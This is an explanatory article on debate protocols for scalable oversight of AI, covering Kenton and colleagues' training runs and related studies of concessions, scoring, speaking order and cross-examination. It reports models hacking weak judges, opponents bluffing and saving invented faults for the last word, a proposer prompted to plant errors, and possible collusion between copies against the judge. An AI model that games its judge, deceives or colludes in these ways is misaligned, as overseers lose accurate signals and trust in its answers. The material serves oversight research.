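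Another result helps explain why hacking spreads so easily. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer rewarded with true labels did well on those problems but noticeably worse on new ones, while the proposer rewarded by the judge lost much less of its reward. A trick that works on the judge probably works on any problem, but a mathematical technique may help with only some. Training on a few tasks with a fallible judge could therefore teach a model habits that it carries over to many other tasks.

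### Prompts against rewards

Kenton and colleagues gave the opponent one of two prompts. Under the default "Honest Broker" prompt, the opponent's first duty was to the truth. It was to confirm correct solutions, and misleading the judge would count as a failure. Under the other prompt, it was to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If it could find no error, it was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without admitting that it had found none.

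The opponent's prompt affected how it behaved early in training but made no difference by the end. Both versions attacked and quibbled in the same way, and the honest broker, which had often conceded early on, rarely did. This happened because the reward favors quibbling over conceding. Suppose the judge is 95% likely to accept a correct answer after the opponent confirms it and 85% likely after a quibble. Quibbling then triples the opponent's expected reward, from 0.05 to 0.15, and the reward includes no penalty for dishonesty.

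The same force can work in a developer's favour. In another set of runs, the team told the proposer to deceive the judge by solving the problem in its private reasoning, planting a subtle error, and confidently presenting a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, often clumsily. In one early solution, the proposer found no valid number but gave 1024 as its answer anyway. In another, it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

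After further training, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as under the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues think being correct was the easier way to win. The proposer recovered with or without an opponent, so the recovery is not a benefit of debate. As in the main runs, training against an opponent raised the peak and kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer.

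The difference was larger when the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Under the normal prompt, a proposer without an opponent hacked this judge very quickly. Under the deceptive prompt it took longer, apparently because the proposer spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction. A proposer with an opponent did not show this rapid hacking.

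In some of these runs, the opponent was also instructed to mislead by defending wrong solutions and inventing faults in correct ones. Training did not stop it from inventing faults, and the weak judge often believed them. This is expected, since the opponent earns a reward for any fault the judge believes, whether or not it exists. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, but the proposer's accuracy still rose to roughly the same peak as with normal prompts. This resembles the third row of the table, where the correct answer stays ahead despite unfair critiques.

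Kenton and colleagues describe prompted deception as a relatively mild test. The model had never been rewarded for deceiving anyone, and it only had to stop following one paragraph of instructions. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct, and they leave testing this to future work.

### Why the opponent has to keep learning

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the opponent has to learn alongside the proposer, even though training two players is slower and more complicated than training one. In preliminary experiments, they used existing models as opponents without training them further, and the results were similar to or worse than those with no opponent. The same was true of a version that permitted draws.

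The max-min formula suggests a reason. The inner minimum covers every critique the opponent could make, but a frozen opponent makes only the critiques it already tends to make. If it regularly misses a certain kind of error, the proposer can learn to make errors of that kind. A frozen opponent and a frozen judge together give the proposer just another fixed source of reward. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong training will find the flaws in any fixed source, however intelligent, unless something in the process counteracts this.

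There is little evidence on how much of the benefit comes from the opponent's learning. The frozen-opponent runs were preliminary, and the paper describes them in one sentence. It also cites a related experiment that approximated training by sampling many responses and keeping the best. In that experiment, critiques improved accuracy, but optimizing the opponent added little. The two findings may be compatible, because training can produce new behaviour, while sampling can only select from what a model already does.

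Simpler changes to the judging also failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps, which ought to make checking easier, lowered its peak accuracy and made it decline faster afterwards.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) takes a different approach to the same problem. It traces hacking to judges that score an answer without a reference to compare it with, and argues that larger or more varied judges won't help when a plausible answer is easier to find than to verify. Its remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the model's. This depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem, whereas an opponent adds the ability of the stronger model. The paper treats debate as a separate,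 complementary method.

### Limits on what the opponent may say

All the results above depend on a word limit that has little to do with the theory. In the main runs, the opponent's critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the opponent lost reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to its private reasoning.

Without the rule, critiques became much longer and the opponent won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour whoever had written more. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. In terms of the worked example, the judge accepted answers so rarely, right or wrong, that being right no longer gave the proposer a reliable advantage. The opponent also benefits from seeing the solution first, because it can fit its attack to what the proposer said.

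Training went similarly under all three word limits and reached similar peaks. At 150 words, the opponent became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads by default to hacking of the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

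A word limit can also prevent the opponent from explaining a real error. The error in the minimum problem took a few sentences to explain, but an error deep in a long proof might take a page. If the opponent cannot explain it, the wrong answer keeps most of its support. In the example, good critiques brought the wrong answer down from 0.80 to 0.30. If a word limit let them bring it down only to 0.65, it would again score higher than the correct answer at 0.60. The limit therefore has to be tight enough to prevent bluster and loose enough to permit an explanation, and on harder problems there may be no length that does both.

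The team also tested whether the opponent could do better than in the main runs. They kept the proposer's solutions fixed and used the true labels to reward the opponent. It learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The opponent could evidently recognize many errors that it struggled to convey to the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

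### Does it matter if the opponent lies?

Kenton and colleagues accept that the opponent may argue unfairly, and their post compares it to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt or innocence. They would consider the protocol to be working correctly even if the opponent lied, because they only want the protocol to produce a correct and well-behaved first answer from the proposer. If the opponent attacks everything as hard as it can, only a very convincing solution will survive.

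The worked example supports this up to a point. Lies do no harm to the incentive as long as they lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of correct ones, but nothing guarantees that they will. A real error limits what the proposer can say in its defence and gives the judge something to verify, whereas the opponent can invent an error in any answer without effort. The better the opponent becomes at inventing errors, the less its success depends on whether the proposer was right. In the parallel experiment described earlier, spurious critiques led the judge to reject many correct answers, but the proposer's accuracy still rose. This shows that correct answers can still rank above wrong ones when the judging is quite unfair, but not how much unfairness the ranking can withstand.

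In the transcripts, the opponent also behaved less like a lawyer than the comparison suggests. It pointed to specific mistakes when there were any, but it also wrote in capitals and insisted that a solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw and that the judge must rule against it. Kenton and colleagues call these attempts silly and say they do not inspire confidence.

A further difficulty is that the proposer and opponent share weights. A developer can discard the opponent's critiques after training, but the model that learned to write them will also answer users. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will stop bad habits from spreading, as when a model learns to tamper with its code's tests and comes to act as if the ends justify the means. By that reasoning, rewarding a model for bluffing in half of its training might affect how it behaves outside the opponent's role. Their measurements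 cover accuracy on mathematics and would not detect this. Separate weights for the two roles would reduce the risk but double the memory the models need.

Their argument also applies only to training. Someone who uses a debate to check an answer relies on the critique itself, so an opponent that lies or does not try is a problem. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both players do their best to win, but two copies of an already misaligned model could collude against the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect to avoid this by starting with models that are not inclined to collude and using the reward to keep them that way. For checking answers, they suggest training the models to debate first, then occasionally running a full debate after deployment.

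It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to tasks without definite answers. Mathematics makes the results measurable, but it was an awkward test in one respect, because the judge had to rule on the final answer and a flawed argument can still reach the right number. Showing that a step was wrong therefore did not prove the answer wrong, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Questions of judgement or taste may have no final answer to check, and persuasive nonsense could be harder to tell from a good argument. Kenton and colleagues propose to study such tasks by training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth.

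## When the opponent may agree, concede or draw

An opponent that attacks every answer will sometimes persuade the judge to reject a correct one. The obvious remedy is to let the opponent concede by accepting the proposer's answer. A concession should help a weak judge, since it comes from a stronger model that had a reason to object. But whether the opponent concedes depends on the reward it gets for doing so.

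### Why concessions disappear

Under constant-sum rewards, the opponent's reward is the probability that the judge rejects the answer. If the opponent concedes, the judge will almost always accept the answer, and the opponent earns roughly zero. Attacking therefore never earns less than conceding, and it earns more whenever the attack has some chance of working. This is true even if the opponent is certain that the answer is correct.

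If an opponent earns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed attack or a concession, training would remove the habit of conceding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opponent concedes half the time, and that its attacks succeed 30% of the time against correct answers and 80% of the time against wrong ones. Training reinforces whatever scores above average on the same answer. Against a correct answer the average reward is 0.15, so attacking scores 0.15 above average and conceding scores 0.15 below. Against a wrong answer the average is 0.40, so attacking scores 0.40 above average and conceding scores 0.40 below.

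An opponent that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should first stop conceding to wrong answers. For a while, a concession would become a better sign that an answer is correct. Then the opponent would stop conceding to correct answers too, and the sign would disappear. A judge who rarely falls for bad critiques would slow this down but not reverse it, because the opponent would get only slightly more reward for attacking a correct answer than for conceding.

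The opponent conceded less often as the Google DeepMind runs went on, even though the default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The judge had to declare either the proposer or the opponent the winner, so an opponent that confirmed a solution was asking the judge to pick the proposer. The judge's prompt also warned that the opponent had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. The default prompt gave no such instruction, though the trained opponent behaved much that way.

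Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the change, since the opponent learned to classify solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for that. Their experiment rewarded the opponent equally for recognizing correct and wrong solutions, whereas a constant-sum debate gives it no reward for recognizing a correct one.

### Paying the opponent to concede

The following derivation is an illustration with invented success rates, not an experimental result. A developer could give the opponent a fixed reward, c, for conceding. The opponent then attacks when its chance of winning by attack, q, is greater than c, and concedes when q is smaller.

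Suppose again that attacks succeed with probability 0.3 against correct answers and 0.8 against wrong ones. The opponent's best move depends on the payment as follows:

| Payment for conceding | Correct answer (attack succeeds 0.3) | Wrong answer (attack succeeds 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | Attack | Attack |
| **0.5** | Concede | Attack |
| **0.9** | Concede | Concede |

A concession separates correct answers from wrong ones only if c lies between the two success rates. If c is below both, the opponent attacks every answer, as it does under constant-sum rewards, and if c is above both, it accepts every answer.

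An opponent will often be unsure whether an answer is wrong. If it gives that a probability of w, its chance of a successful attack is 0.3(1 − w) + 0.8w, or 0.3 + 0.5w. It attacks when w is above 0.4 if c is 0.5, but only when w is above 0.8 if c is 0.7. The payment therefore also determines how likely an error must seem before the opponent attacks, and a developer who worries more about missed errors than about false alarms would choose a lower c.

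Suppose the judge is so weak that attacks succeed with probability 0.6 whether or not the answer is correct. The opponent then attacks every answer if the payment c is below 0.6 and concedes every answer if c is above it. No payment makes its choice informative, even if it knows which answers are wrong. Paying for concessions therefore works only if the judge responds differently to good and bad critiques. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar problem with their weakened judge, which the opponent easily swayed with bluffs, including invented quotations.

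Even with a better judge, c would be hard to set. The two success rates may differ between subjects. If they are 0.05 and 0.55 in one subject and 0.6 and 0.9 in another, no single payment lies between the two rates in both subjects. The rates also change as the opponent learns. If it gets better at inventing faults, its success rate against correct answers might rise from 0.3 to 0.55, and a payment of 0.5 would no longer lead it to concede when the answer is correct. Measuring the rates requires knowing which answers are correct, so a developer would have to measure them on questions with known answers and assume that they also hold for the questions debate is intended for.

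### When agreement pays both players

Rewarding the opponent for conceding also changes what the proposer earns. The developer can add this reward to the total, so that the proposer still gets 1 when the opponent concedes, or take it out of the proposer's reward, which keeps the game constant-sum. The table below shows the proposer's expected reward, continuing the illustration with c at 0.5. It adds a wrong answer that is hard to refute, against which attacks succeed with probability 0.45.

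| | Correct answer | Wrong, easy to refute | Wrong, hard to refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No payment** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| **Payment added to the total** | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| **Payment taken from the proposer** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

When the opponent gets no reward for conceding, the correct answer earns the proposer 0.15 more than the wrong answer that is hard to refute. Either kind of reward removes that advantage, because the opponent concedes to both answers. A wrong answer can then earn as much as a correct one without being as convincing, as long as refutation is unlikely enough that the opponent prefers the reward. Adding the reward to the total does raise the penalty for errors that are easy to refute from 0.50 to 0.80, so it helps most with errors that a debate would probably have exposed anyway.

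Adding the reward for conceding to the total creates another danger. The two players together earn 1.5 instead of 1 when the opponent concedes, so both can gain from agreement. An opponent that cares only about its own reward in the current debate would still attack an easily refuted wrong answer, since attacking earns 0.8 and conceding earns 0.5. But suppose that the players swap roles and each expects the other to return a favour. If both always propose easily refuted wrong answers and always concede, each earns 1 as proposer and 0.5 as opponent, for a total of 1.5 over two debates. If both attack instead, each earns 0.2 as proposer and 0.8 as opponent, for a total of 1.

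Those players would also earn 1.5 by proposing correct answers and conceding to them, but they can earn just as much by agreeing on wrong answers, without the work of solving the problem. Constant-sum rewards remove this incentive.

It is uncertain whether training would lead to such an arrangement. In the Google DeepMind runs, the update for each turn used only that turn's reward. A similar method would not directly reward an opponent for the proposer's gain from its concession. Collusion would be more likely between models that already cooperate before debate training. A concession can be dishonest. When Kenton and colleagues instructed an opponent to mislead the judge, it sometimes conceded to plainly flawed mathematics early in training.

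The proposer-critic format of Elasky and colleagues allows the opponent to agree, in which case both players can win. If a developer used those verdicts as rewards, the expected reward for agreeing would be the probability that the judge accepts an undisputed answer, rather than a fixed c. If the judge accepted undisputed wrong answers 90% of the time, agreeing would have an expected reward of 0.9 and a good attack only 0.8, so the opponent would do better not to point out the error. The format creates the right incentive only if the judge is fairly sceptical of answers on which both models agree. Elasky and colleagues found that an opponent helped some judges reject wrong answers, but they trained no models, so their result doesn't show whether the opponent would keep objecting once agreeing was rewarded more.

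### Draws and undecided debates

A draw that gives each player 0.5 is equivalent to a concession in which c is 0.5 and comes out of the proposer's reward. The draw's effect depends on who can call it.

If the opponent can call a draw without the proposer's agreement, it does so whenever its chance of winning is below one half. In the example above, it calls a draw against the correct answer and attacks the wrong answer that is easy to refute. The judge learns something from the draw, but the proposer gets 0.20 less for being right.

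If a draw requires both players to agree, it should almost never happen, because in a constant-sum game any draw that one player prefers to a verdict is worse for the other. A proposer with the correct answer expects 0.70 from a verdict and would refuse a draw. A proposer with the easily refuted answer expects 0.20 and would welcome one, but its opponent would refuse. Both players might agree if the contest is exactly even or if they disagree about their chances.

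The judge could also be allowed to leave a debate undecided, as in Anthropic's 2023 design, where the debaters had assigned sides. A judge who cannot follow an argument then doesn't have to guess. But if an undecided debate splits the reward equally, a losing debater has a reason to confuse the judge. The proposer with the easily refuted answer could raise its reward from 0.20 to 0.50 by making the debate impossible to follow, and an opponent facing a correct answer could raise its reward from 0.30 to 0.50 in the same way.

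Giving both players zero reward for an undecided debate would remove this incentive for confusion. But their rewards would no longer add up to a constant, and both players would benefit from making the judge confident. They could do this by arguing clearly, but also by taking turns to lose quickly.

In the 2018 version of debate, the players may also give the same answer before any argument begins. If the rules treat this as a draw, two copies of one model will often draw on questions where they make the same mistake, and the reward will not push them to correct it. The developer could sample new answers until the two differ. This restores the contest, but it becomes slow once the model almost always gives the same answer, which may happen long before its answers are correct.

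There is little experimental evidence about draws. The preliminary Google DeepMind debates that allowed them did no better than training without an opponent, which suggests that adding a third outcome isn't an easy way to make the opponent fairer. But Kenton and colleagues don't give the payoffs for a draw or the rule for calling one, so the result doesn't show that every version fails.

### Scoring each argument

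Debaters receive all these rewards once, at the end of the debate. The forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposed scoring each argument in turn, with scores that are not zero-sum, to make a beaten player concede.

The post assumes that every dishonest argument has a defeater, meaning a reply that explains to the judge what is wrong with it. Its author worried that honest arguments might also have defeaters, namely dishonest replies that the judge would believe. A losing player could then keep replying, and whoever spoke last would win. That player would never concede, because an even chance of speaking last is better than certain defeat.

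Ordinary zero-sum scoring of each argument does not solve this. Suppose a player who makes a convincing reply takes one point from the other player. A player with no honest arguments left can stop, for no gain, or lie. A player who lies gains one point, then loses it if the other player refutes the lie. If p is the chance of refutation, the lie is worth 1 − p on average, which is never less than zero.

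Under the post's rule, a refuted player loses two points, but the player who refuted them still gains only one. If p is the probability of refutation, the lie is then worth 1 − 2p, so it loses points on average once refutation is more likely than not. If p is 0.8, the value of the lie falls from 0.2 to −0.6, and the player does better to concede.

In the comments, a reader named Rohin objected that the larger penalty would also deter honest players. Suppose one player lies and the other knows the honest refutation. If the liar has probability r of finding a convincing reply, refuting the lie is worth 1 − 2r. When r is 0.6, the value is −0.2, so the honest player concedes instead of refuting the lie. Under the zero-sum rule, the refutation would be worth 0.4, and the player would make it.

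The author agreed that this was a serious problem. For the rule to work, players must refute lies more than half the time and defeat honest arguments less than half the time. This resembles the condition on c, which also had to fall between the success rates against correct and wrong answers. The author called the requirement on honest arguments a high bar and did not claim to have a training method that would meet it.

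Rohin also argued that if every argument has a defeater, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest from dishonest arguments. But if some honest arguments have no convincing reply, a zero-sum verdict at the end already rewards honesty, and there is no need to judge each step. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* concedes in an added note that it offered little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. The note still prefers a weaker assumption than Rohin's, that convincing dishonest replies may always exist but are harder to find during training.

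The author's worry about zero-sum rewards also remained partly justified. A player who is honest except when the only honest move is to concede may do no worse than a completely honest player if the other player refutes every lie, and does better if the other player sometimes misses one. Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium that isn't very stable. The opponent in the Google DeepMind runs moved roughly toward this strategy. Rohin thought a second player's refusal to concede might matter little if the developer uses only the first player's answer.

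### Experts told to resolve their disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced competition with cooperation. Two experts, called consultants, answer a question independently. If they disagree, they try to work out together which of them is right, and either may adopt the other's answer. The idea comes from human mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it.

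The study used two pairs of experts, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges in the main comparison were the weaker GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The multiple-choice questions came from three difficult collections, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which the experts disagreed and one of them was right.

In each of up to five turns, an expert reread both arguments, listed every point of conflict, and said who had the stronger case on each. It then kept or switched its answer and reported low, medium or high confidence. The discussion stopped when the experts agreed. The judge saw their final reasoning and could still overrule them.

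In the debates used for comparison, each expert had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In another comparison, called double consultancy, the experts argued for their answers separately without seeing each other's arguments. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
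| **Debate** | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| **Double consultancy** | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| **Disagreement resolution** | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| **Stronger expert's first answer** | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. After Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time, it won in 11 of 12. But debate was a weak baseline, because a judge who tossed a coin between the experts' two answers would have scored 50%, slightly better than the average after debate.

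The advantage over double consultancy came entirely from the pair of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better when the experts never spoke to each other. Averaged over both pairs, a developer who knew which expert was stronger could have done slightly better by taking that expert's first answer than by using the discussion.

The judge contributed very little. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, endorsed their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The protocol's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the experts agreed on the right answer, and in at least a third of cases they must have agreed on the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

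How readily an expert concedes seems to matter a good deal. GPT-4o adopted the other expert's answer in 86% of its moves, while Kimi K2 Thinking did so in 35%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude began with the correct answer in 63.6% of its disagreements with GPT-4o. After the two discussed the questions, the judges were right only about 38% of the time, compared with about 57% after double consultancy. In many of these cases, the expert that started with the right answer must have abandoned it.

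The experts' confidence was a poor guide to these mistakes, because they were often highly confident when they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues converted confidence to a probability, counting high confidence as 0.75, and squared its difference from the outcome, so lower scores are better. High confidence in a wrong answer scores about 0.56. Average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 when experts moved to a wrong answer or kept one, and from 0.07 to 0.14 when they moved to a correct answer or kept one.

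These scores also weaken the paper's theoretical case. Jiang and colleagues prove that cooperation beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the experts' confidence is accurate enough. They show that the chance that both experts finish with the correct answer is at least 1 − 8β, where β is the larger of their average squared errors at the end. This bound falls to zero when β reaches 0.125. Averaged over all their moves, the four models scored between about 0.24 and 0.27. Unless they were much better calibrated in their last turn, the proof guarantees nothing about these experiments.

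With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 percentage points higher than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for stronger ones. A judge who can follow an argument can benefit from a continued dispute, which early agreement cuts short.

Jiang and colleagues consider their protocol structurally safer than debate because experts no longer gain by out-arguing each other. They assume that the experts follow instructions, and acknowledge that dishonest models would leave both protocols vulnerable. They did no training, so the experts had no reward to pursue. If the judge's approval became that reward, the experts would probably receive about 0.997 for agreeing, based on GPT-4o-mini's record, whether or not the answer was correct. Continuing to object would realistically bring them far less, so they could learn to agree immediately.

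Jiang and colleagues prompted an expert to make the other feel validated and reach agreement quickly. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67% and 69%. But a prompt is a poor substitute for a reward. In the Google DeepMind runs, training removed the difference that the opponent's two prompts had made. Jiang and colleagues also excluded every question on which the experts began with the same wrong answer, and two models that learned to agree for its own sake would produce many more such cases.

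## Who speaks first and who speaks last

Speaking last gave the opponent two advantages in the main Google DeepMind runs. It read the proposer's solution before writing its critique, and nobody replied to the critique before the judge voted. The first speaker in a debate can frame the question but has to commit to a position before hearing any objections. Later speakers can adapt to what has already been said, and the last speaker can say things nobody has a chance to answer.

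### Framing, adapting and having the last word

In Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own case and left the attacking to the dishonest side. An opponent whose only job is to criticize the proposer's solution can never present its own case. The proposer therefore has the advantage of framing the problem, but its solution stays on the record as a fixed target.

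The invented numbers below illustrate how committing to a solution first can hurt the proposer. The proposer has a correct answer and can write a brief or detailed solution. The opponent can object to missing steps or to a supposed error in the details. Each number is the probability that the judge accepts the answer.

| | Complaint about missing steps | Complaint about a slip |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief solution** | 0.40 | 0.80 |
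| **Detailed solution** | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The order of moves changes how often the judge accepts the same answer. If the opponent reads the solution first, it picks the complaint that best fits it, so the proposer does best with the detailed solution, which the judge accepts half the time. If the opponent had to announce its complaint first, the proposer could write the solution to suit that complaint, and the judge would accept it at least 80% of the time. If neither saw the other's choice, the proposer would do best to write each version half the time, and the judge would accept the solution 65% of the time on average.

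In their post, Kenton and colleagues attribute the opponent's clear advantage in their runs to this ability to adapt. But adapting is also what makes critiques useful, because an opponent that prepares its complaint in advance cannot point to the line where the algebra goes wrong.

Having the last word is a separate advantage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a made-up fault persuades the judge to reject a correct answer 40% of the time if the proposer cannot reply, but only 10% of the time if the proposer can. A real error is harder to explain away, so pointing it out succeeds 80% of the time without a reply and 70% with one. Being right then raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points (from 20% to 60%) when the opponent has the last word, and by 60 points (from 30% to 90%) when the proposer can reply.

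An opponent that speaks before and after the proposer's reply should therefore save its invented fault for the end, where it works four times as often. Giving the proposer the last word would prevent this, but it would also let the proposer finish with an invented defence that nobody can challenge.

### Sequential turns, simultaneous turns and swapped positions

A protocol can leave these advantages with whichever debater has them, give them to both debaters at once, or alternate them between the debaters.

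| | Who frames the question | Who can adapt | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential turns** | The first speaker | Every later speaker | The last speaker |
| **Simultaneous turns** | Both debaters | Both, but only to earlier rounds | Both debaters |
| **Swapped positions** | Each debater once | Each debater in turn | Each debater once |

The sequential turns of Irving and colleagues let each statement answer the one before it, but they leave all three advantages in place.

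With simultaneous turns, both debaters write without seeing the other's statement, then read each other's statements before the next round. Barnes and colleagues adopted this arrangement because they worried that speaking first or last gave an advantage. In each round of their 2019 rules, both debaters simultaneously made an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters, and then simultaneously objected to the other's argument. Each debater therefore had to present a case as well as attack one, which also dealt with the problem of framing.

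When debaters speak simultaneously, the judge still ends up with two final statements that nobody has answered, so both debaters have a reason to save their boldest claims for the last round. If the opponent's job is to examine a solution, the proposer has to present it first, so only the later statements can be simultaneous.

Swapping positions means holding the debate twice, with each debater going first once, and averaging the verdicts. A debater who wins 50% of the time when speaking first and 80% when speaking last averages 65%, whichever position it had in the first debate. This makes comparing two debaters fairer but does little for training. Each debate still rewards the last speaker for making claims that the opponent has no chance to answer, so both debaters can learn to do it. Swapping also takes twice the work and requires two debaters who can do each other's job. Swapping is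 still useful when debaters take turns simultaneously, because the judge has to read one statement first.

### An opponent that learned to wait

In the training runs by Wells and colleagues that produced the spurious critiques mentioned earlier, the opponent always had the last word. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both proposer and opponent on the harder problems in MATH, a widely used set of competition mathematics problems. The main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, but a parallel set of runs used the same Qwen model as judge.

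The two-turn version consisted of a solution and a critique. The four-turn version added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the opponent. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer with the judge alone, which they called consultancy, and another with the true answers. They expected consultancy to do worst and training with the true answers to do best. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems. The program compared each player's reward with the average for the same role on the same problem.

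The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate scored between consultancy and training on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the four results were too close to tell apart. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, so an opponent could add little.

In the four-turn runs with Llama, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened with Qwen, but more slowly and to a lesser degree. The proposer kept improving anyway, apparently because its best solutions were still the most likely to be accepted.

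Transcripts showed that two of the opponent's habits led to the rejections. The opponent learned to write extremely harsh critiques whether or not they were justified, repeating in emotive language that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn version, it also learned to say in its opening critique that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer nothing to rebut, and then to declare the solution wrong in its final response. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab. With the invented numbers above, an opponent would learn to do the same, because a false charge succeeds far more often when it comes too late for a reply.

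The researchers blame two features of the rules. The opponent is always rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong and gets nothing for honest criticism, and it speaks last in both versions. The back-stab is fairly good evidence that the last word matters separately from adaptation, because the opponent could have adapted to the solution in its first critique but waited. The evidence isn't conclusive, because waiting let the opponent both read the rebuttal and have the last word.

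Speaking last was also not enough by itself to ruin the judge's performance in the main runs of Kenton and colleagues. Their limit of 150 words per critique probably helped, whereas Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens, which is several hundred words.

Another difference, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. Easy problems may also have encouraged the opponent to bluff. If a proposer is right nine times out of ten, an opponent that only reports real errors loses at least nine debates out of ten.

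Wells and colleagues suggest two repairs. The opponent could receive a large penalty when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, or both debaters could make their final statements simultaneously. For the penalty, someone would have to decide which critiques are spurious, and if that is the same weak judge, the proposer gains a reason to call every critique spurious. Simultaneous final statements would let the proposer prepare for a back-stab, but it would have to guess what the attack will be. Wells and colleagues don't know whether repairs like these would produce a sound protocol or only expose subtler failures.

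They also acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Each result they plotted comes from a single run, which cost roughly $250 for 100 steps. They hoped for a positive result and put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They did not test an opponent that stays fixed while the proposer learns, or remove the prompt instruction telling debaters to seek the truth. They therefore make no claim about which training method is better. The opponent's habits are probably the more reliable finding, since they appeared with both judges.

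The researchers have since begun testing changes to the rules, including debates that compare two solutions. Kenton and colleagues report in their August 2026 paper that the proposer itself took up the bold type, capitals and accusations when they let it speak last in debates before a weakened judge.

### Cross-examining an earlier copy

A debater can also exploit the order of speaking by making an ambiguous claim early and deciding later what it meant. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater claims there are five, by adding three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater objects that only 7 lies between 5 and 10, the dishonest one can reply that "between" included 5. If the honest debater objects instead that this counts 5 twice, the dishonest one can reply that "between" excluded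 5.

One clarifying question would settle that case, but the physics debates contained harder ones. In a problem about an iceberg with air trapped inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills out of the tub. The ice alone does displace more water once the air escapes, but water spills only if the ice and air together displace more, and they don't. The debater meant the ice when defending one step and the whole iceberg when defending the other. Explaining this switch to a judge in 250 characters did not work reliably.

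Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the other debater, restored to the moment just after it made the claim. The copy hasn't seen the later objections, so it cannot choose the meaning that best avoids them. In the iceberg debate, the honest side would ask whether "displacement" covers only the ice. If the copy says yes, the honest side attacks the step from the ice to the spilling water. If it says the air counts too, the honest side attacks the claim that the whole iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking.

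If the copy gives different answers to the same question, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction. The rules allow a debater to ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. A copy that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time would contradict itself at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. The rule also creates a small risk for honest debaters. One that gives the same answer 99% of the time would still give a different answer at least once in nearly 10% of sets of ten, and a hostile questioner would quote it.

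The questioning takes place outside the debate, so it takes almost none of the judge's time. It stops a debater from adapting its definitions but still lets it respond to arguments. In the mathematical model of debate, suppose the debaters disagree about a very long computation, and the judge can't read even one of its intermediate states in full. The honest debater can ask the early copy of its opponent for a single digit of any state, which in effect forces the opponent to settle the whole computation in advance. Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

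A program can easily restore an earlier copy of a language model by running the model again on the earlier part of the transcript. In one substitute for human debaters, each side has two members, and one of them leaves the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent tailored an answer to the later debate, the opponent's absent partner reads only the earlier part and answers the same question. The debater's partner then tries to identify which of the two answers came from the absent partner, and a correct guess wins the debate.

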